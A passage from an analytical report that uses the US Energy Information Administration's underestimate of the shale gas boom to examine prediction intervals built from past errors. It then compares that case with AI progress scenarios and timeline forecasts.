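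By 2008, though, the technique was well proven, and some analysts could see that the official numbers were out of date. True (2008) reported on a November 2008 study by FACTS Global Energy, a consultancy in Singapore, that compared AEO2008 with EIA's own short-term forecast from October. In the short-term forecast, gas output grew by 6.8 percent in 2008 and 4.3 percent in 2009, against 0.9 and 0.5 percent in AEO2008.

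The consultants attributed the growth to heavy investment in unconventional gas, especially in the Barnett. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Study*, they noted predictions of equally large increases in the Haynesville and the Marcellus, and concluded that EIA needed to modify AEO2008. Output rose 7 percent over the two years, compared with 11 percent in the short-term forecast and 1.4 percent in AEO2008. The recession probably explains part of the shortfall from the 11 percent forecast.

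This evidence would have justified a high case in which production from the Haynesville and Marcellus grew as it had in the Barnett, though not a central forecast of 24 Tcf for 2013. As early as AEO1993, EIA wrote that rock of very low permeability might hold very large amounts of gas, and that nobody knew the volumes or the costs with any precision. But its ranges did not include a case that fully reflected this uncertainty.

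### Building a range from past errors

An empirical prediction interval is a band around a new projection whose width is based on the errors of earlier projections. Forecasters can calculate one without knowing what might make the new projection wrong, whether shale or something else, but they must assume that future errors will resemble past ones.

Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tested whether bands based on past errors describe the uncertainty in the AEO better than its side cases do. They collected projections of 18 quantities, including oil and gas output, prices, coal use and electricity sales, from editions going back to 1982. They built the bands from 1985 to 2002 data and tested them on AEO2003 to AEO2014, leaving out AEO2009 because EIA had revised its Reference case without revising the side cases.

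The study compares four ways to build a band:

| Method | Where the width comes from | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Raw errors | The actual distribution of past errors | Reference case, shifted by the typical past error |
| Centred errors | The same distribution, moved so that its median is zero | Reference case |
| Normal, from errors | A bell curve with the standard deviation of past errors | Reference case |
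| Normal, from history | A bell curve with the standard deviation of past changes in the quantity itself | Reference case |

Kaack and colleagues group the errors by how many years ahead EIA was projecting, so the bands usually widen for years further ahead. For prices, they use the logarithm of the ratio between the projected and actual price, because a price can triple but cannot fall by more than 100 percent.

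Their later figures show how wide a price band has to be. Seven years after an edition's starting year, the standard deviation for the inflation-adjusted gas price is 0.68 in logarithms, or roughly a factor of two. Around AEO2006's projection of $4.72 for 2012, one standard deviation in each direction runs from about $2.40 to $9.30. The actual price was just below the bottom, at about $2.30 in the same dollars. (That standard deviation comes from editions up to 2016, so nobody had it in 2005.)

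#### How the score works

A band can always catch the outcome if it is wide enough, so the test has to reward narrow bands as well as accurate ones. The study uses the continuous ranked probability score, which one can write as

score = D − S / 2

D is the average distance between the values in the forecast and the actual outcome. S is the average distance between two values drawn at random from the forecast. Lower scores are better. For a single-number forecast, S is zero and the score is the size of the error. Spreading the forecast out raises S, which lowers the score, but it also puts some values further from the outcome, which raises D. On average, a forecaster gets the best score by stating the true probabilities.

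AEO2008's Reference case, for example, projected 2010 gas output 9.5 percent too low, so as a single number it scores 9.5. The technology, LNG and commodity cost cases ranged from 19.2 to 19.5 Tcf. Kaack and colleagues treat the highest, lowest and Reference cases as equally likely, which gives the three together a score of 9.0. The side cases barely improve the score because they were all wrong by nearly the same amount as the Reference case.

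A normal distribution based on the two-year errors of AEO1994 to AEO2005 has a spread of 6.2 percent and scores 6.3. If output had instead matched the Reference case exactly, the single number would have scored 0 and the normal distribution 1.4. The wider forecast scores slightly worse than the single number when the projection is right, but it improves the score by more than that when the projection is badly wrong.

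#### What the test found

The normal distribution built from past errors scored best on 9 of the 18 quantities, including crude oil and gas output, and first or second on 14. Kaack and colleagues report that it beat the side cases on all 18 by a statistically significant margin, though they write "almost all" in a figure caption, perhaps because the figure also includes a harder comparison. On average, only 14 percent of outcomes fell between the lowest and highest side cases. With a well-calibrated normal forecast, about 68 percent would fall within one standard deviation of the mean.

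The study acknowledges that EIA doesn't assign probabilities to its cases, and adds a more lenient test that treats the distance to the farthest side case as one standard deviation. The best of the four methods still did significantly better for every quantity except petroleum consumption. The study also quotes EIA's statement in AEO2017 that it "addresses the uncertainty inherent in energy projections by developing side cases", which a reader could reasonably take as a claim that the cases show how uncertain the projections are.

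The Reference case did not do well as a single forecast either. Assuming no change from the latest value was more accurate for 10 of the 18 quantities. Extending a straight line through the last seven years was significantly more accurate for eight, although Kaack and colleagues chose seven years because that length worked best in the test period. They think the no-change forecast's success is probably specific to that decade, when several long trends stopped, such as the growth in electricity sales.

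Assuming that gas output would stay at the latest figure in each edition would have been more accurate than the published projection for only some editions. For AEO2010, this assumption would have missed 2013 output by 15 percent, while the projection missed by 22 percent. For AEO2008, it would have missed by 22 percent, while the projection missed by 20 percent.

The statistical significance is somewhat doubtful. The test covers 11 editions, and only five had outcomes at the longest horizon in the main comparison. Those editions share the same recession and shale boom, so their errors are not independent evidence. Kaack and colleagues examined the correlation between errors but treated it as negligible when they calculated significance. The period also contained unusually large surprises, which favours wide bands. I trust the finding that the side cases were too narrow more than the exact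 margin by which the ranges based on past errors outperformed them.

### The same test for gas output

EIA's table of past gas projections is enough to repeat the exercise for the boom itself, using only errors that a forecaster could have known, or nearly known, at the time. The five-year errors of AEO1994 to AEO2002, in percent, were

−1.3, −0.5, +0.6, +12.3, +12.3, +13.2, +9.1, +14.1, +12.6

where a plus sign means that the projection was too high. Their root mean square, found by squaring the errors, averaging them and taking the square root, is 10.1 percent. It serves as the standard deviation of a band centred on the Reference case. The next table does the same for two other editions, all with 2013 as the target. The bands extend two standard deviations in each direction and should contain about 95 percent of outcomes if errors follow a normal distribution.

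| Edition | Years ahead | Past errors used | Standard deviation | Band for 2013, Tcf | Miss | Miss in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEO2006 | 7 | AEO1994–1998 | 14.1% | 15.3–27.3 | −19.3% | 1.4 |
| AEO2008 | 5 | AEO1994–2002 | 10.1% | 16.1–24.3 | −20.1% | 2.0 |
| AEO2010 | 3 | AEO1994–2005 | 7.2% | 16.5–22.1 | −22.2% | 3.1 |

Actual output was 24.28 Tcf, which is well inside the band for AEO2006, at the edge of the band for AEO2008, and well outside the band for AEO2010. If errors were normally distributed, the chance of one at least that large in the same direction would be about 1 in 12 for AEO2006, 1 in 40 for AEO2008 and 1 in 1,000 for AEO2010. Adding AEO2006's error for 2009, which was almost known when EIA prepared AEO2010, still leaves AEO2010's error at about three standard deviations.

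The band for AEO2008 is 8.2 Tcf wide, while that edition's technology and LNG cases spanned 1.9 Tcf for 2020, seven years further out. The top of the band is also higher than the combined total of roughly 22.6 Tcf that EIA projected for production and net imports in 2030. A company planning an import terminal would therefore have seen a real possibility, absent from every published case, that the country would not need foreign gas.

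But all the large errors that made the band wide were overestimates. No five-year projection in the record had been more than 1.3 percent too low. The band reaches up to 24.3 Tcf only because a normal distribution is symmetrical, so EIA's past overestimates also widened the allowance for underestimates.

The other methods show how much the range depends on that assumption. Applying the nine raw errors directly to AEO2008 gives a range of 17.0 to 19.7 Tcf. Centring the errors on their median raises the top of the range to 22.5 Tcf. Past projections were 8.0 percent too high on average, and a forecaster who corrected for that would have lowered the projection for 2013 from 19.4 to 18.0 Tcf and missed by 26 percent. Kaack and colleagues likewise found that for most quantities, past bias did not predict future bias well.

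How one measures the spread matters too. Kaack and colleagues use the standard deviation around the average error, which for these nine errors is only 6.5 percent. AEO2008's miss would then be 3.1 standard deviations instead of 2.0. The root mean square seems the better choice for a band centred on the Reference case, because it counts a run of errors in one direction as a sign that the projections are unreliable. (Their own estimate for this horizon, from editions between 1982 and 2016, is 11.6 percent, but it includes errors from the boom.)

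The nine errors also contain less information than nine independent observations would, because the six large ones all come from 2002 to 2007, when output failed to grow as EIA had projected. Early in 2002, the same table contained only the first three errors, with a root mean square of 0.9 percent. AEO2002's miss for 2007 was 14 times that. Including editions from the 1980s would have widened the band, but the example shows that the method can fail badly after a calm period. The method would have worked for AEO2008 largely because another surprise had just occurred.

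For AEO2010, the band for three years ahead was narrow because earlier short-range projections had usually been fairly accurate. But EIA was projecting a decline just as output accelerated, and its past projections included no comparable error.

### Later tests of the method

The next table tests the bands on years after the study by applying the standard deviations that Kaack and colleagues published in 2017 to the AEO2014 Reference case. The bands again extend two standard deviations each way. This is not quite a fair forecast, because the published values draw on two later editions, but they do not use the outcomes for 2020 and 2025.

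| Quantity | Reference case | Standard deviation | Band | Outcome | Miss in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas 2020, Tcf | 29.1 | 12.4% | 23.3–38.7 | 33.8 | 1.1 |
| Gas 2025, Tcf | 31.9 | 11.6% | 25.9–41.5 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| Crude 2020, mb/d | 9.5 | 13.3% | 7.5–12.9 | 11.3 | 1.2 |
| Crude 2025, mb/d | 9.0 | 16.7% | 6.7–13.5 | 13.6 | 2.0 |

Three of the four outcomes fall inside the simple band, and the fourth is just above it. For oil, the band did better than the High Resource case of the same edition, which was already too low by 2019. However, all four outcomes were above the central projection, and for both fuels the gap was larger in 2025 than in 2020, as one would expect when a projection has the wrong growth rate. If the gap keeps growing, outcomes will eventually fall outside a band centred on that projection.

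*Quantifying Uncertainty in Energy Forecasting* (Agovic, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, applied the same four methods to EIA's monthly *Short-Term Energy Outlook*. It covers 17 quantities from 2004 to 2024 and forecasts up to two years ahead. Forecasts of physical quantities such as crude output were fairly accurate, but forecasts of fuel and electricity prices had much larger errors.

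In this test, the actual distribution of past errors generally performed better than the normal distribution, whereas the normal distribution did better for the annual outlook. Monthly forecasts provide far more past errors to work with, so the observed distribution is probably closer to the true one. Agovic found that the normal distribution understated the likelihood of extreme price spikes. Agovic also reports in the thesis that forecast biases reversed after 2008, much as they did for gas in the annual outlook.

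An interval based on past errors does not explain what would cause a high or low outcome. The band for AEO2008 reached 24.3 Tcf but did not show that the gas would come from shale, that it would be cheap, or that import terminals would stand idle. A planner needs such details to decide what to build. Kaack and colleagues therefore recommend publishing scenarios to explain how the system might change, together with past errors to show how far the projections tend to miss.

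## What the shale case can and cannot teach about AI scenarios

People often argue about whether future progress in artificial intelligence will be "discontinuous", meaning that it leaps far ahead of its earlier trend. During the shale boom, gas output exceeded the official projection ranges of the 2000s. It did so without a discontinuity by a published definition, although the boom looks like one in hindsight.

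### Was shale a discontinuity?

For AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, researchers looked for sudden advances in 38 technological trends, to judge how likely one is in AI. They measure an advance in years:

discontinuity = (progress since the last reading / earlier progress per year) − years since the last reading

For exponential trends, progress means the change in the logarithm. A result of 10 years or more counts as a moderate discontinuity and 100 or more as a large one. A discontinuity is "robust" if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new reading to count as a departure from it.

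The calculations in the next table are this report's, because AI Impacts did not study shale. They use total output from EIA, shale output from EIA's *U.S. Shale Production* (2022), the earlier growth rate of shale output from EIA's 2011 outlook, and the rough break-even prices for vertical Barnett wells given above.

| Measure | Earlier trend | Advance tested | Discontinuity, years |
|---|---|---|---|
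| Total output, year by year | Linear from the 1986 low | 2018: +3.4 Tcf | 8 |
| Total output, as one step | +0.10 Tcf a year, 1986–2005 | 2005–2013: +6.2 Tcf | 51 |
| Record total output | +0.46 Tcf a year, 1930–1973 | 2011: 1.2 Tcf above the 1973 record | −35 |
| Shale output, year by year | +17% a year, 2000–2006 | 2010: +72% | 2 |
| Shale output, as one step | +17% a year, 2000–2006 | 2006–2010: +48% a year | 6 |
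| Break-even price | −1% a year (illustrative) | Early 1990s to 1999: −39% | about 40 |
| Break-even price | Barnett's own progress, 1985–1996 | Early 1990s to 1999: −39% | none |

Total output grew by a little under 4 percent a year from 2005 to 2013. If the trend is measured from the 1986 low, no single year since 2005 reaches the threshold of ten years' progress at the earlier rate. The closest is 2018, long after the boom was widely known. This result depends heavily on the starting point. Output in 1990 was nearly the same as in 2005, so a trend that starts in 1990 is almost flat, and 2006 then counts as a jump of 27 years' progress. Output rose by 2.5 percent that year and was still below its 2001 level, so AI Impacts would be unlikely to call the jump robust.

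The third row tracks the best value reached so far, following AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Under this rule, progress that resumes after a long pause does not count as a leap, and American gas output in 2011 was still 35 years behind its pre-1973 trend.

Total gas output changed smoothly partly because shale replaced gas from declining fields. Shale output rose by about 2.0 Tcf from 2007 to 2009, while output from conventional gas wells on land and offshore fell by about 1.2 Tcf, according to EIA figures reprinted by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS 2013). But shale output on its own also passes the test, because it had already been growing by 17 percent a year. Four years of growth at 48 percent a year put it only six years ahead of that earlier trend.

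Costs are the best place to look for a leap, but the cost evidence is poor. The cost of a whole well is misleading, because a horizontal Barnett well cost more than five times as much as a vertical one had in 1999. The break-even price of vertical wells fell sharply, but whether that counts as a leap depends on the earlier trend used for comparison. Against a trend of 1 percent a year, the fall represents about 40 years of extra progress. But the gas that companies expected from a Barnett well had nearly doubled between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s, and compared with that earlier progress, the fall was not a leap. If there was a leap, it came in the late 1990s, in a field that supplied less than 1 percent of the country's gas.

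This fits the pattern AI Impacts found elsewhere. Leaps of at least ten years of progress occurred in 13 of its 16 trends for product features, such as ship size, but in only one of eight trends in a mixed group that includes whole industries and society at large. Nuclear weapons were a leap of about 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight, but were not clearly an advance in energy per dollar. The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain leaps, so they treat their frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar trends.

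### What "continuous" would mean for AI

AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten years of earlier progress in two of the AI trends it checked, the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the accuracy of image recognition when the AlexNet system appeared in 2012. This offers limited reassurance, because ten years of progress is an extremely large jump in a fast-moving field. One common measure of AI progress, from the research organisation METR, is how long a person would need for the software tasks that a system can complete half the time. In 2025 METR found that this length was doubling every seven months. Ten years of that trend is 17 doublings, or a factor of about 140,000. A new system would have to advance from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person some 70 working years to count as a moderate discontinuity.

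*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who uses a looser idea of continuity. He expects merely very powerful AI, perhaps enough for 50 percent economic growth, to arrive before incredibly powerful AI, probably by years. Progress could be continuous in his sense and still be faster than any economic growth on record.

For a planner, the time between plans matters more than the time between measurements. Gas output never jumped from one year to the next, but a company that made its plans in 2005 and looked again in 2013 would have found half a century more progress than it expected. An AI scenario published in 2026 and used until 2030 carries the same risk, even if no single system surprises anyone.

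### Who has compared AI with shale?

Several investors have compared the AI boom to the shale boom. In October, Gladwyn's *The shape of the AI boom is shale* (2025) argued that the right precedent for AI is shale rather than the dotcom bubble, because shale drilling succeeded and reshaped the world's energy supply. A month later, Bloomberg's *AI Spending Frenzy Echos Early Go-Go Days of Shale, Currie Says* (2025) reported a more worried comparison by Jeff Currie of the investment firm Carlyle, who likened the technology companies' spending to that of shale producers before a price crash wiped out $2.6 trillion in share value. Axios' *The 2010s oil bust could tell us AI's future* (2025) points out that oil companies served a slow-growing market whose size they largely knew.

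These comparisons are about whether investors can lose money on a technology that works, not about missed projections. *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (2021) shows that the International Energy Agency underestimated new solar capacity for a decade while repeatedly revising its figures upward, much as EIA did with gas. The paper does not mention AI as a parallel. Some AI forecasters do borrow methods from energy planning. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, based its AI scenarios partly on the oil company Shell's scenarios and on the socio-economic pathways used in climate research.

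The following comparison between EIA's side cases and AI scenarios therefore has no published source, and it warrants the same caution as any analogy.

### How the AI scenarios are built

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper, describes four scenarios for AI progress. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 is about as capable as in 2025. If it slows, AI handles well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. If it continues, AI handles many professional tasks that take people a month. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people in cognitive work generally.

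The paper scores AI on nine abilities, such as language, memory and physical manipulation, from 1 to 5, where 5 is human level. Leading systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on each. In the four main scenarios, many abilities change together, while eight variants explore narrower differences, such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital Only AI". Before the boom, EIA rarely changed its supply assumptions together.

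Of the uncertainties the paper lists, a gas forecaster would look hardest at the use of AI to develop AI, because it resembles the feedback in drilling, where cheaper wells led to more wells and more practice. Hobbs and colleagues cite trials in which coding assistants raised programmers' speed or output by 26 to 30 percent, and another in which experienced developers became about 20 percent slower while believing they had sped up. All of these trials used tools from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to current systems, but they show that researchers disagreed even about whether the tools sped up work or slowed it down. Because the scenarios are narratives supported by extrapolated trends, not runs of a model like NEMS, a reader cannot switch the feedback off and see how much of the acceleration remains.

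*AI 2030 Scenarios*, from the UK Government Office for Science, has five scenarios, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off", but only three paths for the technology itself: slower, continued or rapidly accelerating progress. The scenarios also differ in other ways, such as how widely people adopt AI, whether it replaces workers and whether countries cooperate. Varying these conditions corrects a fault in EIA's outlooks, which held laws fixed even in cases where abundant oil was likely to change them. However, five scenarios cover only a small share of the possible combinations. If four such questions had just two answers each, they would make 48 combinations with the three paths.

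Unlike the two government sets, *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a single detailed storyline, with dates and numbers, in which companies automate AI research and capabilities then surge. The whole plot depends on this kind of feedback, which EIA's cases mostly lacked. A single storyline gives no range of outcomes, but its dated predictions make it much easier to check than the government sets.

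The OECD paper has the opposite problem. Its range for 2030 runs from a plateau in AI progress to AI that broadly surpasses people, and Hobbs and colleagues found no grounds to exclude any part of it. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions. The range would pass the test that EIA failed, but mainly because almost no outcome could overshoot it. Kaack and colleagues scored energy forecasts with a rule that penalises wide ranges for this reason, but the rule cannot score the OECD scenarios because they have no assigned probabilities.

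The range of capabilities is wide enough, but the range of assumed growth rates may not be. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that METR's task length, measured for tasks that systems complete 80 percent of the time, doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, the length would grow about 20,000-fold in five years, compared with about 380-fold if it doubled every seven months. A modest error in the growth rate, repeated for years, also threw off EIA's gas projections.

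### The record so far

Progress in 2025 on the quantitative measures in the *AI 2027* scenario was about 65 percent as fast as predicted, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). At that pace, the events the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen in the spring of 2029.

The grade depends partly on how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, which nobody measures well. The AI Futures Project told readers in a reply that its original estimate had been too high, because it had not yet seen the trial in which developers became slower. By its later estimate, AI helped researchers about as much at the end of 2025 as the forecasters had thought it did at the start. They suspect this makes the grade too harsh, since the starting level was wrong as well as the speed. The scenario was too cautious about AI companies' revenue. One of the forecasters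 wrote in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue was ahead of the scenario's predictions and had moved further ahead since the grading.

Older AI forecasts have mostly erred by predicting progress too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report, the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s. Cotra correctly expected larger computations to keep producing more capable systems. But the blog's author no longer finds her central date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the 2050s, plausible. There is no general agreement that AGI has arrived, so this is a change of opinion and not yet a failed forecast. If that opinion is right, her report resembles AEO2006, which assumed more than enough gas in the ground but was badly wrong about when it would become cheap.

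*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report whose text language models largely drafted under the researchers' direction, describes a survey of AI experts in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, in one year. That shift is weak evidence that the next revision will also bring the date closer. EIA revised its shale gas projections upward five times, but its previous run of revisions had gone steadily downward and ended just before the boom.

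A forecast's accuracy in its first few years is also weak evidence of whether it will prove right. The gas outlooks of 1996 to 2002 looked much too high at first, and AEO2007 looked almost exactly right, but later years reversed both assessments. If AI 2027 is right about the feedback but has it strengthening too early, progress could lag the scenario at first and catch up later, whereas the gap will widen if AI 2027 is wrong about the feedback. One year of results cannot distinguish these cases, especially since the forecasters are uncertain how much AI helps researchers.

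Kaack and colleagues used errors from decades of energy outlooks to build intervals, but no one can yet do the same for AI forecasts. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes a start by checking forecasts from a survey held at the start of that year, and the survey's organisers repeated it for 2026. However, these forecasts look only one year ahead, and EIA's short-range errors before 2010 did not indicate how far AEO2010 would miss three years later.

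### Where AI differs from gas

AI progress has no agreed unit of measurement like the cubic foot of gas. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, experts put machines that outperform people at every task at 2047 and the full automation of labour at 2116, 69 years later, although the two targets sound alike. AI tests also stop being useful, often within two years, because systems reach the top score or have seen the questions in training. Someone comparing AI progress with a scenario from 2026 may therefore have to switch measures partway through, which can hide an overshoot or create the appearance of one.

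Gas production beat the projections even though falling prices held back drilling. AI developers might also earn less per task as AI gets cheaper, but they can use AI to build better AI, and gas had no equivalent use. AI also faces limits on funding and electricity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the cost of the computing behind a leading system grew 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024. Five more years at that rate would multiply the cost by about 170, and investors will pay for that only if the returns keep coming. Hobbs and colleagues also cite an estimate that power supply will begin to limit the growth of training runs around 2030.

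Gas forecasters had about a decade of warning in public data on individual wells. AI researchers have a comparable public record of the computing power used for the largest systems, which has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, but not of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Sarma and colleagues think that the share of AI research done by AI is the most important early sign of rapid gains, and they suggest rethinking long timelines if it passes 50 percent. AI companies are best placed to measure that share, but competition and fear of regulation give them reasons to keep the figures private. In some ways, a scenario builder in 2026 is worse informed than a gas analyst in 2008, who could look up every producing well in the Barnett.

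### Was shale chosen because it surprised?

Energy projections missed the shale boom, but a list of expected breakthroughs that never came would seem to teach the opposite lesson. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) reviews the inventions that Arthur C. Clarke extrapolated from past progress. By 2020 the world still lacked most of them, including fusion power, weather control and colonies on other planets. The paper adds failed predictions about AI, such as self-driving cars in 1958 and 2016. Clarke blamed forecasting errors on failures of nerve and imagination, which suggests that forecasters should lean towards predicting progress. The paper replies that forecasters can also fail to imagine obstacles.

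EIA's outlooks allow a fairer count of successes and failures because they listed new sources before anyone knew which would succeed. Of the sources discussed in the 2006 to 2008 outlooks, at least six fell short of projections: coal-to-liquids, oil shale, Arctic gas, imported LNG, deepwater oil and oil from carbon dioxide injection. Two, shale gas and tight oil, did far better than projected. The later collapse of the Monterey estimate shows that even shale could disappoint. Someone who took the boom as a reason to raise every projection for a new technology would have been wrong most of the time.

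The evidence that EIA's ranges were too narrow holds despite this objection, because Kaack and colleagues found the same fault across quantities that mostly had no boom. Some of those quantities, such as electricity sales, came in below the projections, so the idea that surprises tend to be upward depends on the choice of shale as the example.

One reason the two successes outweighed the six failures is that a new source of gas can exceed its projected output many times over, but it can fall short by no more than that output because production cannot go below zero. AEO2008 projected 2.8 Tcf of net LNG imports and 2.0 Tcf from Alaska for 2030, so those two sources could fall short by at most 4.8 Tcf. It also projected 2.2 Tcf of shale gas for 2030, but companies produced 28.0 Tcf in 2021.

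That arithmetic works for gas because customers do not care which source their gas comes from, so abundance in one source makes up for failure in another. AI abilities may not add up this way. A long job often needs reasoning, memory and reliability together, and a system that completes each of ten steps correctly 90 percent of the time finishes the whole job only 35 percent of the time. If a weak ability limits the whole job, a large advance in another ability raises overall performance much less than shale raised total gas supply. If AI systems can be used to repair their own weakest abilities, the upward surprise could be larger than any in the gas record.
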